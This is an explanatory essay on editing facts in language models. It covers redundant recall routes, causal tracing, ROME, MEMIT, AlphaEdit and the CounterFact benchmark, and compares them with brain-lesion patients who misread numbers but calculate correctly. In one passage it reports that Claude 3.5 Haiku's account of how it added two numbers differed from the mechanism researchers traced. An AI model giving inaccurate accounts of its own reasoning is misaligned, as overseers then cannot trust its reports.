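# Whether Editing a Fact in a Neural Network Changes Every Route by Which the Network Can Recall It

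## What it means to edit a fact, and how a network can hold one fact more than once

Model editing means changing a trained language model so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. For example, a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" might complete it with "Lyon" after an edit. Researchers have proposed such edits to keep models up to date, correct single mistakes and remove sensitive information. The field has grown fast, and *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) counts at least 17 papers on it from 2023 alone. An edit can work on the question it targets but fail on a slightly different one, possibly because the network has more than one internal way of arriving at "Paris" and the edit changed only some of them.

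In this literature, a fact has three parts: a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. An edit is meant to replace the object. In practice, the editor chooses a prompt that expresses the subject and relation, and changes the model's answer to that prompt. Ideally, anything that depends on the fact changes too, while unrelated facts stay the same. Hase and colleagues show that it can be unclear what should change. If a model is edited to treat Obama and Trudeau as compatriots, there is no way to tell whether it should now count both as American, both as Canadian or both as something else. A rephrased question is simpler, because it has the same correct answer as the original. If an edit replaces Paris with Lyon as the capital of France, but the model still answers "Paris" when the question is reworded, the edit is incomplete.

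### How a transformer completes a sentence

Current language models use a design called the transformer. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains it with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final token, "in", to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

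Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. It consists of many attention heads, small units that work in parallel, each copying something from certain positions to others. The MLP sublayer (for multi-layer perceptron, a plain two-layer network) works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Both add to it, so that at every token and every layer

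new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running total, the residual stream, as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Whatever one component adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. The final scores are a linear function of the stream, apart from a rescaling step at the end. A researcher can therefore split the score of "Paris" into the amounts that individual heads and MLP sublayers contributed, and measure, for example, that one head adds 3.

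*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) tested how a fact reaches the prompt's last token in two older open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly. The researchers blocked the last token from attending to the subject, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the effect at earlier layers. After further interventions, the researchers inferred three steps. First, early MLP sublayers add associated material to the subject's last token (for "Iron Man" the researchers could read off Marvel, Stark and armor). Next, information about the relation moves to the prompt's last token. Attention heads in the upper layers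 then extract the attribute that fits the relation.

They saw this kind of extraction in roughly 70% of predictions, so roughly 30% went some other way. *MicroLens* (2026), which presents a viewer for the residual stream, reports directly observing information move from the subject to the last token.

### Adding up to an answer

The last step involves more than a single lookup. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, analysed how models complete prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mostly using Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Some heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome, whatever the question. One of these heads raises the score of "basketball" even when the question is about Michael Jordan's country. Other heads attend to the relation and raise the scores of countries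 in general, including Spain as well as Italy. Mixed heads do both, and MLP sublayers at the last token raise the scores of many countries at once. Italy scores highest because it gets contributions based on both the subject and the relation. The dataset was small and hand-written, but the pattern also appeared in the other models they examined more briefly.

Their toy example tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, a separate circuit adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias gives "false" a score of 1.5. Both circuits must contribute for "true" to outscore "false", so 6 passes with a score of 2 and 4 fails with a score of 1.

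Here, a route is a set of components that is enough to produce the answer. Other writers use the terms pathway, path or circuit; the glossary in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) defines a circuit as the path through a model's components that computes some behaviour. Redundancy means that more than one route leads to the same answer. Scores are sums of separate contributions, which makes redundancy possible but does not establish it, since each contribution may be too weak to produce the answer by itself.

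*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) provides better evidence for redundancy. For most of the facts examined, it found at least one alternative set of layers that was sufficient to retrieve the fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) adds that different parameters support the same fact when the task changes.

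How much each route contributes can also vary with the kind of fact. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) looks at facts tied to a date, where the date can influence the answer through the subject's tokens or more directly. Among instances where at least one of these channels clearly helped, both did in 42–66%. The subject channel's share of the effect differed between offices people held and sports teams they played for, by 0.29 to 0.44 depending on the model. The balance between routes may therefore differ between the relation an edit was tested on and another relation.

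### Switching off, copying and reading out

Researchers look for routes with three main tools. One is ablation, which means switching off a component, for instance by replacing its output with zeros or with its output on an unrelated prompt, to see what the network can no longer do. A component can matter even if removing it does little damage, because other components may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some late MLP sublayers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

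This does not necessarily mean that a spare copy of the fact has come into use. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) studied a task where the model must choose the right name to finish a sentence. The seven heads that followed the paper's quantitative law were all counterweights, which already opposed the ablated components in the intact model. A counterweight can raise the score when it weakens its opposition, even if it does not store the answer. Parallel channels also do not have to compensate for each other. In the work on dated facts, weakening the channel through the subject did not strengthen the direct one.

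Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find which of them determine the answer. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", saves the values at "Italy" in some layer, and inserts them at "France" in a run on "The capital of France is". If the output changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the copied values were enough to change the answer. Patching is better than ablation alone for finding routes because it can test whether values are sufficient as well as whether they are necessary.

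A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property, such as truth or falsehood, from a model's internal values. It takes only those values as input, not the prompt. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person thinks a claim is true. But a probe can detect a property that the model doesn't use. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore include use, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity, among the conditions a representation must meet to count as belief-like.

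### Ways of making an edit

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sorts editing methods into three families. Locate-and-edit methods, such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, pick the layers thought to store a fact and compute a small change to their weights. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes this as a mainstream approach. Finetuning trains the model further on texts that contain the new claim and lets training determine which weights change. In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), those texts are many machine-written documents that treat the claim as true. Stating the new fact in the prompt changes no weights, so the old answer stays in them and the new one lasts only while the text remains in the prompt.

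Work on finetuning in particular often asks whether a model "believes" the new fact. Here the word means only a disposition to answer and reason as if something were true. This is close to part of the ordinary philosophical notion of belief. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a disposition to treat a content as true in any reasoning where it is relevant. Whether language models have beliefs in a fuller sense remains in dispute. Hase and colleagues ask, for example, whether a model has one set of beliefs or only expresses those of whatever character the context suggests.

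The modest sense can be tested without settling that. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a model 16 differently framed prompts about the same uncertain case and tested whether a single number for its degree of belief could predict the responses. The number predicted them well for highly capable models and much less well for weaker ones. An edited model can fail this kind of test by treating the new fact as true under some framings and false under others. The philosopher Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, calls such cases "in-between" because it is not quite right to say either that the belief is present or that it is absent.

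### Overwriting and suppression

An invented example shows how an edit can change one route to a fact and miss another. A network has two routes for recalling the capital of France. Route A adds 3 to the score for Paris, route B adds 2, and no other city scores anything. Someone edits route A so that it adds 8 to Lyon instead. On the original question, Lyon wins 8 to 2. A user then rewords the question, and the new wording activates route A at only a fifth of its strength. Route A now adds 1.6 to Lyon while route B still adds 2 to Paris, so the network answers Paris again.

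If the editor had also changed route B so that its 2 went to Lyon, the rephrased question would have given 3.6 for Lyon and 0 for Paris.

| Invented example | Route A adds | Route B adds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 3 to Paris | 2 to Paris | Paris, 5 to 0 |
| Only A edited, original question | 8 to Lyon | 2 to Paris | Lyon, 8 to 2 |
| Only A edited, rephrased question | 1.6 to Lyon | 2 to Paris | Paris, 2 to 1.6 |
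| Both edited, original question | 8 to Lyon | 2 to Lyon | Lyon, 10 to 0 |
| Both edited, rephrased question | 1.6 to Lyon | 2 to Lyon | Lyon, 3.6 to 0 |

Editing both routes is overwriting, because neither route carries the old answer any more. Editing only route A is suppression, because the other route still carries the old answer but the new one outweighs it. Chughtai and colleagues mention a similar suspicion about ROME, that it may only introduce a "loud" fact.

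Asking the original question does not distinguish overwriting from suppression. With only these two cities as possible answers, the softmax gives Lyon a probability of about 99.8% after the edit to route A alone, slightly more than the 99.3% Paris had before the edit. On the rephrased question, Paris returns with a probability of about 60%. A stronger edit would survive more rephrasings. If route A added 12 to Lyon, the new answer would win on this rephrasing, 2.4 to 2, but lose on a wording that drove route A at a tenth of its strength. Passing more rephrasings is therefore some evidence of overwriting, but a strong enough suppression passes them too. Ablation is more decisive in this toy network. With route A switched off after the edit, the output is Paris if route B still carries the old answer and Lyon if it does not.

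Real networks are messier than this. Routes can share components, a later route can depend on what an earlier one wrote into the stream, and experimenters have no list of all the routes. A negative result therefore covers only the routes they tested. To judge an edited network, we need to know which routes the researchers tested and whether the old answer survived in any of them. The same applies to an injured brain that has lost one way of using a piece of knowledge.

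## Brain-lesion patients who misread numbers but calculate with them correctly

In the 1990s and early 2000s, the neurologist Laurent Cohen and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene tested a series of patients in Paris who misread numbers aloud but used the same numbers correctly in other tasks. One patient would read 3 − 1 as "nine minus one" and then correctly answer "two". The patient seems to have calculated from the written 3 rather than the spoken "nine". Such cases suggest that the brain has more than one route from a written number to its use, and that an injury can damage one route and leave another working.

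### Three codes for a number

Cohen and Dehaene interpreted these cases using the triple-code model, which Dehaene introduced in 1992. Dehaene's *Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain* describes three forms in which the brain represents a number, each suited to different tasks.

| Code | How it represents 8 | Where in the brain | Tasks that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
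| Visual | The written digit | Lower rear areas of both hemispheres | Working with long numbers, telling odd from even |
| Verbal | The word "eight" | Language areas of the left hemisphere | Reading aloud, reciting memorised facts such as "three times three, nine" |
| Quantity | A position on a mental number line | Parietal areas of both hemispheres | Judging which number is larger or closer, most subtraction |

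Part of the evidence for a quantity code comes from healthy people. They take longer to decide that 59 is smaller than 65 than to decide that 51 is smaller than 65, although the tens digits alone are enough to answer both questions. They seem to convert each whole number into an amount and compare the amounts, much as they would compare two lengths.

In the model, people can solve a written problem in two ways. They can turn 3 × 3 into the words "three times three" and complete the phrase from verbal memory. People have usually not memorised the answer to 8 − 6, so the brain converts the digits into quantities, subtracts them, and only then finds a word for the result. Addition can be solved either way, because people know some sums by heart and work out others.

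The right hemisphere has the visual and quantity codes but no verbal code. A person whose left hemisphere cannot recognise written digits should therefore still be able to compare numbers but have trouble reading them aloud or recalling their entries in a memorised table.

### Misread aloud, compared correctly

Cohen and Dehaene (1995), in *Number processing in pure alexia*, studied two men, GOD and SMA. A stroke at the back of the left hemisphere had given each man pure alexia, a condition in which people can speak and write but can hardly read. Of 30 written words, GOD read one correctly and SMA two.

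The researchers showed both men pairs of two-digit numbers. When asked to read the pairs aloud, GOD made a mistake on 20 of 22 (91%) and SMA on 39 of 44 (89%). When asked to point to the larger number, each man got all 44 pairs right. GOD read 78 and 76 as "seventy eight, seventy nine", which would make the second number larger, yet he correctly pointed to 78.

With single digits, the purpose of reading made a large difference. Both men saw the same 20 pairs of digits each time:

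| Task | Digits GOD misread | Digits SMA misread |
|---|---|---|
| Name the two digits separately | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Name them as one two-digit number | 45% | 52.5% |
| Name them, then say which is larger | 10% | 15% |
| Name them, then add them | 45% | 35% |

In all but one of the addition trials, the two men gave the correct sum of the digits they had misread. Shown 2 and 4, for example, GOD said "four and six makes ten". The same happened in multiplication. Dehaene gives the example of a patient who read 2 × 3 as "two times five" and answered ten.

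The triple-code model explains this by where the damage occurred. Memorised sums and products need number words as input, and the stroke had disrupted the path from written digits to words. The wrong word therefore went into an intact memory, which returned the correct answer to the problem as misread. When the researchers read the problems aloud, the damaged path was not needed, and GOD made no errors in 40 additions while SMA made two in 20.

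GOD could switch between good and bad reading within a few seconds. In one task he read a sum, worked it out and then judged the answer printed beside it. For 5 + 4 = 9 he said "five and three makes eight, nine, it's false". He misread 42% of the digits he had to add but none of the 24 printed answers. When the researchers told him to ignore the plus and equals signs and name all three digits, his error rate fell to 8%. He had an accurate way of identifying digits throughout, but he did not use it by default when adding.

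### When the misreading stays out of the answer

In 2000 Cohen and Dehaene described a third patient with pure alexia, VOL. The 3 − 1 example comes from that work. VOL could no longer read digits aloud reliably or multiply, but could still compare numbers, subtract, add and do simple divisions fairly well. VOL made errors about half as often when subtracting as when reading the digits.

Cohen and Dehaene (2001), in *Occam's Razor Is Not a Swiss-Army Knife*, report that VOL failed 89% of multiplication problems as easy as 2 × 3 and 1 × 5. VOL's wrong answers fitted the misread digits, as GOD's had. Misreading therefore disrupted VOL's multiplication but often left subtraction intact. According to the triple-code account, multiplication used the misread words, while subtraction used quantities derived directly from the written digits.

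Cohen and Dehaene (1996), in *Cerebral networks for number processing*, tested the hemispheres separately in another patient, a 30-year-old woman. A stroke had destroyed the rear half of her corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two hemispheres. Digits flashed briefly on the left of the visual field go first to the right hemisphere, and in her case the visual information could not cross from there to the language areas. When digits appeared on the left, she made 6% errors in judging whether they were above or below 5 but 42% errors in naming them, and she was at chance in checking whether additions were correct. When digits appeared on the right, she named every one correctly and made 5% errors in checking additions.

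She was also biased towards saying "seven", which she did 44 times although the digit 7 appeared only 25 times. When the researchers asked her to add 1 to each digit, she favoured "eight", and when they asked her to add 7, she favoured "fourteen". The bias must therefore have arisen before the addition, at the step that turned the digit into a word.

NAD, a patient with extensive damage to the left hemisphere, retained only a rough sense of quantity. According to Dehaene, NAD could not tell whether 2 + 2 was 3, 4 or 5 but knew it was less than 9.

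### Losing memorised facts or losing quantity

All these patients kept their sense of quantity but had some verbal impairment. If quantity were just the easier part of arithmetic, or the part harder to damage, any injury might produce this pattern. A stronger test needs patients who lost their sense of quantity but kept their verbal abilities.

Cohen and Dehaene described two patients with contrasting deficits in 1997. After a stroke deep in the left hemisphere, BOO had lost memorised facts such as 3 × 3, along with parts of the alphabet, nursery rhymes and prayers, but could still compare numbers and do simple subtraction. MAR, who had a parietal lobe injury, still knew his multiplication facts and could read numbers aloud, but he got 75% of simple subtractions wrong, with answers such as 6 − 3 = 7. When asked which number lies halfway between two others, he was wrong 78% of the time, and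 once placed 3 midway between 4 and 8. He had little trouble finding the middle of two letters, two weekdays or two musical notes, so the loss was specific to numbers.

Lemer, Dehaene and colleagues (2003) found a similar contrast in *Approximate quantities and exact number words*. They compared the patients with 31 healthy people, who got under 5% of problems wrong in each operation. BRI, a former secretary with a degenerative disease that affected language, got 78% of multiplications wrong and 17% of subtractions. In most of the wrong multiplications, BRI gave the sum of the two numbers instead of their product, such as "nine" for 4 × 5. LEC, a retired midwife with a bleed in the left parietal lobe, did worse at subtraction than at multiplication.

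The researchers had also predicted how each woman would perform on number tasks without symbols. LEC had difficulty judging how many dots a display contained and which of two displays had more, as one would expect if the damage had affected her sense of quantity. BRI did these tasks normally. This is useful evidence because a theory that only treats subtraction and multiplication as separate skills doesn't explain why trouble with subtraction should come with trouble judging dots.

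Another patient's case is closer to the recall of ordinary facts. *Language and calculation within the parietal lobe* (Cohen, Dehaene and colleagues, 2000) describes ATH, a woman whose stroke had damaged the language areas of her brain. When asked 23 questions with numerical answers, she answered nine incorrectly aloud but wrote or traced the correct digits for all nine. For example, when asked how many eggs are in a dozen, she said "sixteen" while writing 12. Someone who had only heard her answer would have concluded that she no longer knew the fact.

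### From a dissociation to separate routes

A dissociation is a pattern in which damage impairs one task but spares another that uses the same information. This alone is weak evidence for separate routes, because the impaired task may just be harder. Reading 47 aloud requires identifying the exact number, while a patient pointing to the larger of two numbers can be right half the time by guessing, and a rough idea of their sizes is often enough.

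To test this, Cohen and Dehaene (1995) counted only the misreadings that reversed the order of the two numbers. If the patients GOD and SMA had relied on the same blurred impression of the numbers for both tasks, these reversals should have been as rare in reading as in pointing. They occurred in 23% of GOD's readings and 39% of SMA's, but never in pointing.

Opposite losses in two patients, known as a double dissociation, can't be explained by one operation being harder than the other. If multiplication were just harder than subtraction, MAR and LEC should not have found subtraction harder. But a double dissociation may not settle how the brain organizes arithmetic. In the main rival theory, from McCloskey and colleagues, the brain has one abstract representation of a number's meaning and a separate process for each arithmetic operation. Damage to different processes could then produce opposite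 losses without any difference in how the brain represents the numbers.

Pillon and Pesenti published an objection to the 2000 study of VOL, arguing that it could not constrain theories of numerical cognition. They considered the proposed architecture too vague and the data too limited, and said that Cohen and Dehaene had not ruled out other explanations. As one alternative, they suggested that VOL might have extracted only an approximate meaning from written digits, which was good enough for comparing numbers but not for reading them.

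Cohen and Dehaene replied that VOL made no errors comparing two-digit numbers that were only two apart. An impression that precise should have produced reading errors of about one unit, but VOL read 83 as 94 and 65 as 92. Pillon and Pesenti had also suggested that in multiplication VOL first misread the digits and then used the spoken words in the calculation. Cohen and Dehaene objected that Pillon and Pesenti's account didn't explain why this would happen in multiplication but not in subtraction.

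These answers deal well with that alternative but less well with the complaint about vagueness. GOD and SMA could not reliably add written digits, while VOL mostly could, and the triple-code model fits both results because it allows people to add either from memory or by quantity. Cohen and Dehaene also admitted that anyone proposing a model with several routes has to explain why a patient keeps using a damaged route when an intact one is available. They proposed that reading aloud uses the direct path from digits to words by default.

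However, the model does make some testable predictions. Cohen and Dehaene say that they predicted VOL's pattern and then looked for it among their patients. Cohen and colleagues also say that a patient who can no longer multiply or subtract but can still add fairly well would count against the model.

A computer simulation raised a more general doubt about inferring separate routes from a specific deficit. *A Superadditive-Impairment Theory of Optic Aphasia* (Mozer, Sitton and Farah, 1997) modelled patients who cannot name an object they see, although they can show how to use it and can name it from a description. The simulation named seen objects by using two pathways in sequence, one from sight to meaning and another from meaning to names. It had no special route for naming seen objects, although one might infer from the patients' deficit that their injury had cut such a route.

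The researchers removed 30% of the connections in the first stage of each of these two pathways and averaged the results over 30 simulated patients. The simulated patients made errors 0.5% of the time when naming from sound and 8.7% of the time when gesturing the use of a seen object. Each of these tasks uses one damaged pathway. Naming a seen object uses both, and its error rate was 36.8%, about four times the sum of the other two. Each pathway could normally correct a slightly distorted signal, but after the damage the first pathway took longer to do so. Meanwhile, it passed its unfinished output to the second pathway, which was also damaged and often settled on the wrong name.

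Nobody ran this simulation on numbers, but it could explain part of what GOD did. Comparing written numbers needs the path from sight to meaning, answering a spoken sum needs the path from meaning to speech, and reading aloud could need both. Slight damage to each path might leave the first two tasks nearly intact and ruin the third.

It explains VOL less well, because VOL's misreadings carried over into multiplication but not into subtraction. If both operations worked from the same meaning, a misreading should have affected both in the same way. It also does not obviously explain why GOD misread 10% of digits before comparing them but 45% of the same digits before adding them. The evidence for more than one route from a written digit to its use is therefore strong, but it is weaker for exactly three codes in the places Dehaene assigns them. Most of these patients come from a single research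 group, though Dehaene cites a replication by Miozzo and Caramazza of the contrast between reading and comparing. *The Calculating Brain*, a review by Nieder (2025), still supports the broader idea that different types of arithmetic knowledge are dissociable in the brain.

A lesion that causes no deficit is harder to interpret. Damage to the right hemisphere rarely disturbs arithmetic, and Cohen and Dehaene noted in 1996 that the right hemisphere may contribute nothing or may duplicate something the left hemisphere can do alone. The same ambiguity arises when researchers ablate part of a language model and its answer stays the same.

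### How far a lesion resembles an edit

The patients are more like a network after ablation than one after an edit, because a lesion cuts or weakens a route, while an edit puts new content into it. Patient GOD did give definite wrong numbers when reading, but they changed from trial to trial and often repeated something he had said a moment earlier. An edit installs one chosen answer and makes it strong enough to override the alternatives.

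The patients show that one route can still produce the correct number when another produces a wrong one. They cannot show which number would be given if both routes contributed to the same output, as the routes to Paris and Lyon did in the invented example. VOL gave the misread digits first and then the correct answer, so did not have to settle on one version of the problem.

### Adding and counting in language models

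Researchers can look for the routes directly in a language model. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, the other works out its last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

The stated method differs from the traced one, much as VOL's spoken version of a problem was a poor guide to how the answer was reached. But neither of the two paths can produce 95 by itself, so they are not redundant in the sense used here. Changing one would be more likely to make the sum wrong than to leave the old answer available through the other.

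In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small open models how often a word appeared in a list. Given "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Yet a probe could read the correct count almost perfectly from both models' internal values, even in the late layers where the wrong answer took over. Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to particular MLP sublayers, roughly 85–93% of the way through the network, and concluded that they overwrite a correct count.

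The probe could have picked up the position of the last token rather than a count, because a higher count also meant a longer prompt in its training data. Even if it did find a count, the model may not use it. GOD's pointing was better evidence on this point, because his own brain had to use the numbers to choose between them.

The ablations also gave mixed support. When Venkatesh switched off the suspected sublayer in the 1B model, its answer for ten words stayed at 8, and its answer for twelve changed from 8 to 16. The ablation corrected neither error, and it changed the correct answer for eight words to 7. The 3B model came closer to the correct counts. When Venkatesh replaced the sublayer's output with its average over lists of different words, the model's answers for ten, eleven and twelve words changed from 14 each time to 11, 11 and 13.

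Changing the format worked better in the larger model, Llama-3.2-3B, which counted all ten correctly with commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the words. It therefore had a working way to count, much as the patient GOD could name the digits of a sum when told to ignore the plus sign. It is less certain whether the correct count was also present and usable when only spaces separated the words, because the commas changed what reached the late layers.

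## The Eiffel Tower moved to Rome and tested with rephrased questions

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) got GPT-2 to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, across from St Peter's Basilica, by changing one of the model's weight matrices. Their paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the method they used, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They wanted to find where a language model stores a fact, then check the answer by rewriting the fact there. Edited models gave the new answers to nearly all of their rephrased questions, but later researchers asked about edited facts in more varied ways and found large gaps in what the edits had changed.

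### Tracing a fact to a place in the network

Meng and colleagues looked for the place with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and answers "Seattle". The researchers save the vector at every token and every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject and usually gets the answer wrong.
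3. In the restored run, they use the same noisy input but put back one of the saved vectors, at one token and one layer. The later layers then run as usual.

The effect of the restored vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model computes its answer there.

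The effect at the subject's name came mainly from the MLP sublayers. Restoring their outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers also restored early vectors while holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The lowest layers then lost their effect, so they seem to matter because they feed the MLP sublayers above them.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP sublayers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

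### Keys, values and the rank-one update

An MLP sublayer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. Meng and colleagues treat this last multiplication as a lookup, in which the input vector k is a key that represents the subject and the output vector Wk is a value that contains information about the subject. One matrix can hold many key-value pairs, although they may interfere with each other.

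To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME needs a key for the tower and a new value that leads to "Rome". It gets the key by placing 50 short random texts before the tower's name and averaging the keys at the name's last token. It uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the model answer "Rome" when that value replaces the sublayer's output at the same token. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the tower as the same kind of thing.

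ROME then changes the matrix in a single step:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ, where Λ = (v₁ − Wk₁) / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W, W′ | The sublayer's second matrix before and after the edit |
| k₁ | The key for the subject, here the Eiffel Tower |
| v₁ | The new value, which leads to "Rome" |
| Wk₁ | The value the matrix gave for that key before the edit |
| C | A matrix that records how the components of ordinary keys vary together, estimated from Wikipedia text |
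| ᵀ, ⁻¹ | The transpose and the inverse of a matrix or vector |
| Λ | The change in value, v₁ − Wk₁, divided by a number that makes the edit exact for k₁ |

The name "rank-one" refers to the added matrix, which is the product of one column and one row. Whatever key comes in, the edit can only add some multiple of the same vector to the output. For any key k, the new output is

W′k = Wk + a(v₁ − Wk₁), where a = (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁).

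The number a is the share of the change that the key receives. For k₁, a is 1, so the output is exactly v₁. Because of the matrix C, a stays small for keys that resemble k₁ only in ways that are common in ordinary text.

For example, suppose the components of ordinary keys are uncorrelated and equally variable, so that C cancels out, and all keys have length 1. Then a is the dot product of k and k₁, which measures how much they overlap. If k₁ = (1, 0) and a rephrased question has the key (0.6, 0.8), then a = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the rephrased question receives 60% of the change.

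Suppose also that every phrasing gave 3 to Paris and 0 to Rome before the edit, and that for k₁ the edit changes these values to 0 and 5. The full change is then −3 for Paris and +5 for Rome.

| Overlap with the edited key | Score for Paris | Score for Rome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original question) | 0 | 5 | Rome |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 3 | Rome |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | Paris |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | Paris |

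The edited matrix answers a rephrased question with Rome when the overlap is above 0.375. Below that, it still gives the old answer, even though the edit worked perfectly on the original question. The same rule applies to other subjects, so the edit will also move the Louvre to Rome if the Louvre's key overlaps too much with the Eiffel Tower's. A good edit therefore needs high overlap with every way of asking about the tower and low overlap with everything else.

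### Editing thousands of facts

ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes MEMIT as effective for up to 10,000 facts.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds protection for facts that should stay the same. It collects the keys of those facts in a matrix K₀ and projects the update Δ so that ΔK₀ = 0. Then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the protected facts keep their values. In practice the protection is imperfect. *BetaEdit* (2026) attributes this to an approximate projection and reports that the disturbance to old facts grows as edits accumulate. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) found that AlphaEdit remained stable up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000.

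The projection can also weaken an edit. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that if the new fact's key lies partly in the protected directions, the projection removes some of the intended change. AlphaEdit's projection also limits which keys an edit can affect, but it doesn't extend the edit to more phrasings of the same question.

### The CounterFact benchmark

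To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to which a model initially assigns low probability. Each record typically has two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, whose correct answer is the old one. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, a neighbouring subject might be another Paris landmark.

An edit succeeds on the original prompt or a paraphrase if the new answer is more probable than the old one. For neighbours it is the reverse, and the old answer should still be more probable. Meng and colleagues reported these success rates for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL and 2,000 to GPT-J, each made separately:

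| Model and method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, finetuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, finetuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary finetuning often changed the neighbours too. Limiting the weight changes protected the neighbours, but the edit then failed on about half of the paraphrases. ROME did well on both neighbours and paraphrases. In one example, the researchers edited GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The model then described Curie as the inventor of the first vaccine, but still said that another physicist, Robert Millikan, worked in astronomy.

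The paraphrase score is lenient, however, because an edit counts as successful whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompts and 62.7 points on paraphrases. The edit was therefore weaker on rephrased questions, although the success rate fell by less than four points.

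### What activates the edit

CounterFact's paraphrases always keep the exact wording of the subject in the edited prompt, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) note in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. In a GPT model, a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower can be found in" produce the same key at "Tower", and both receive the full change. The model can still fail on such a paraphrase, because later layers may not extract "Rome" from the new value, but the paraphrase doesn't test whether the edit covers other keys.

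CounterFact puts unrelated text in front of its paraphrases, which changes the key somewhat. ROME accounts for this by averaging the key over random preceding texts. Neither the benchmark nor the method covers questions that leave out the subject's name.

Informal tests on GPT-2 soon after ROME's release showed that the edit's effect depended heavily on the subject's name. After the Eiffel Tower edit, prompts containing the tower's name led to Rome. When a prompt approached the fact from the other direction, without the name, the model still talked about the Colosseum and could still place the tower in Paris. Another edit changed the model's answer about where cheese comes from. It had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese, but sometimes changed the answer for particular cheeses such as cheddar. This would be expected if the edit spreads to similar keys, whether or not they mean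 the same thing. These tests used only a few examples, and the results varied a lot with the prompt.

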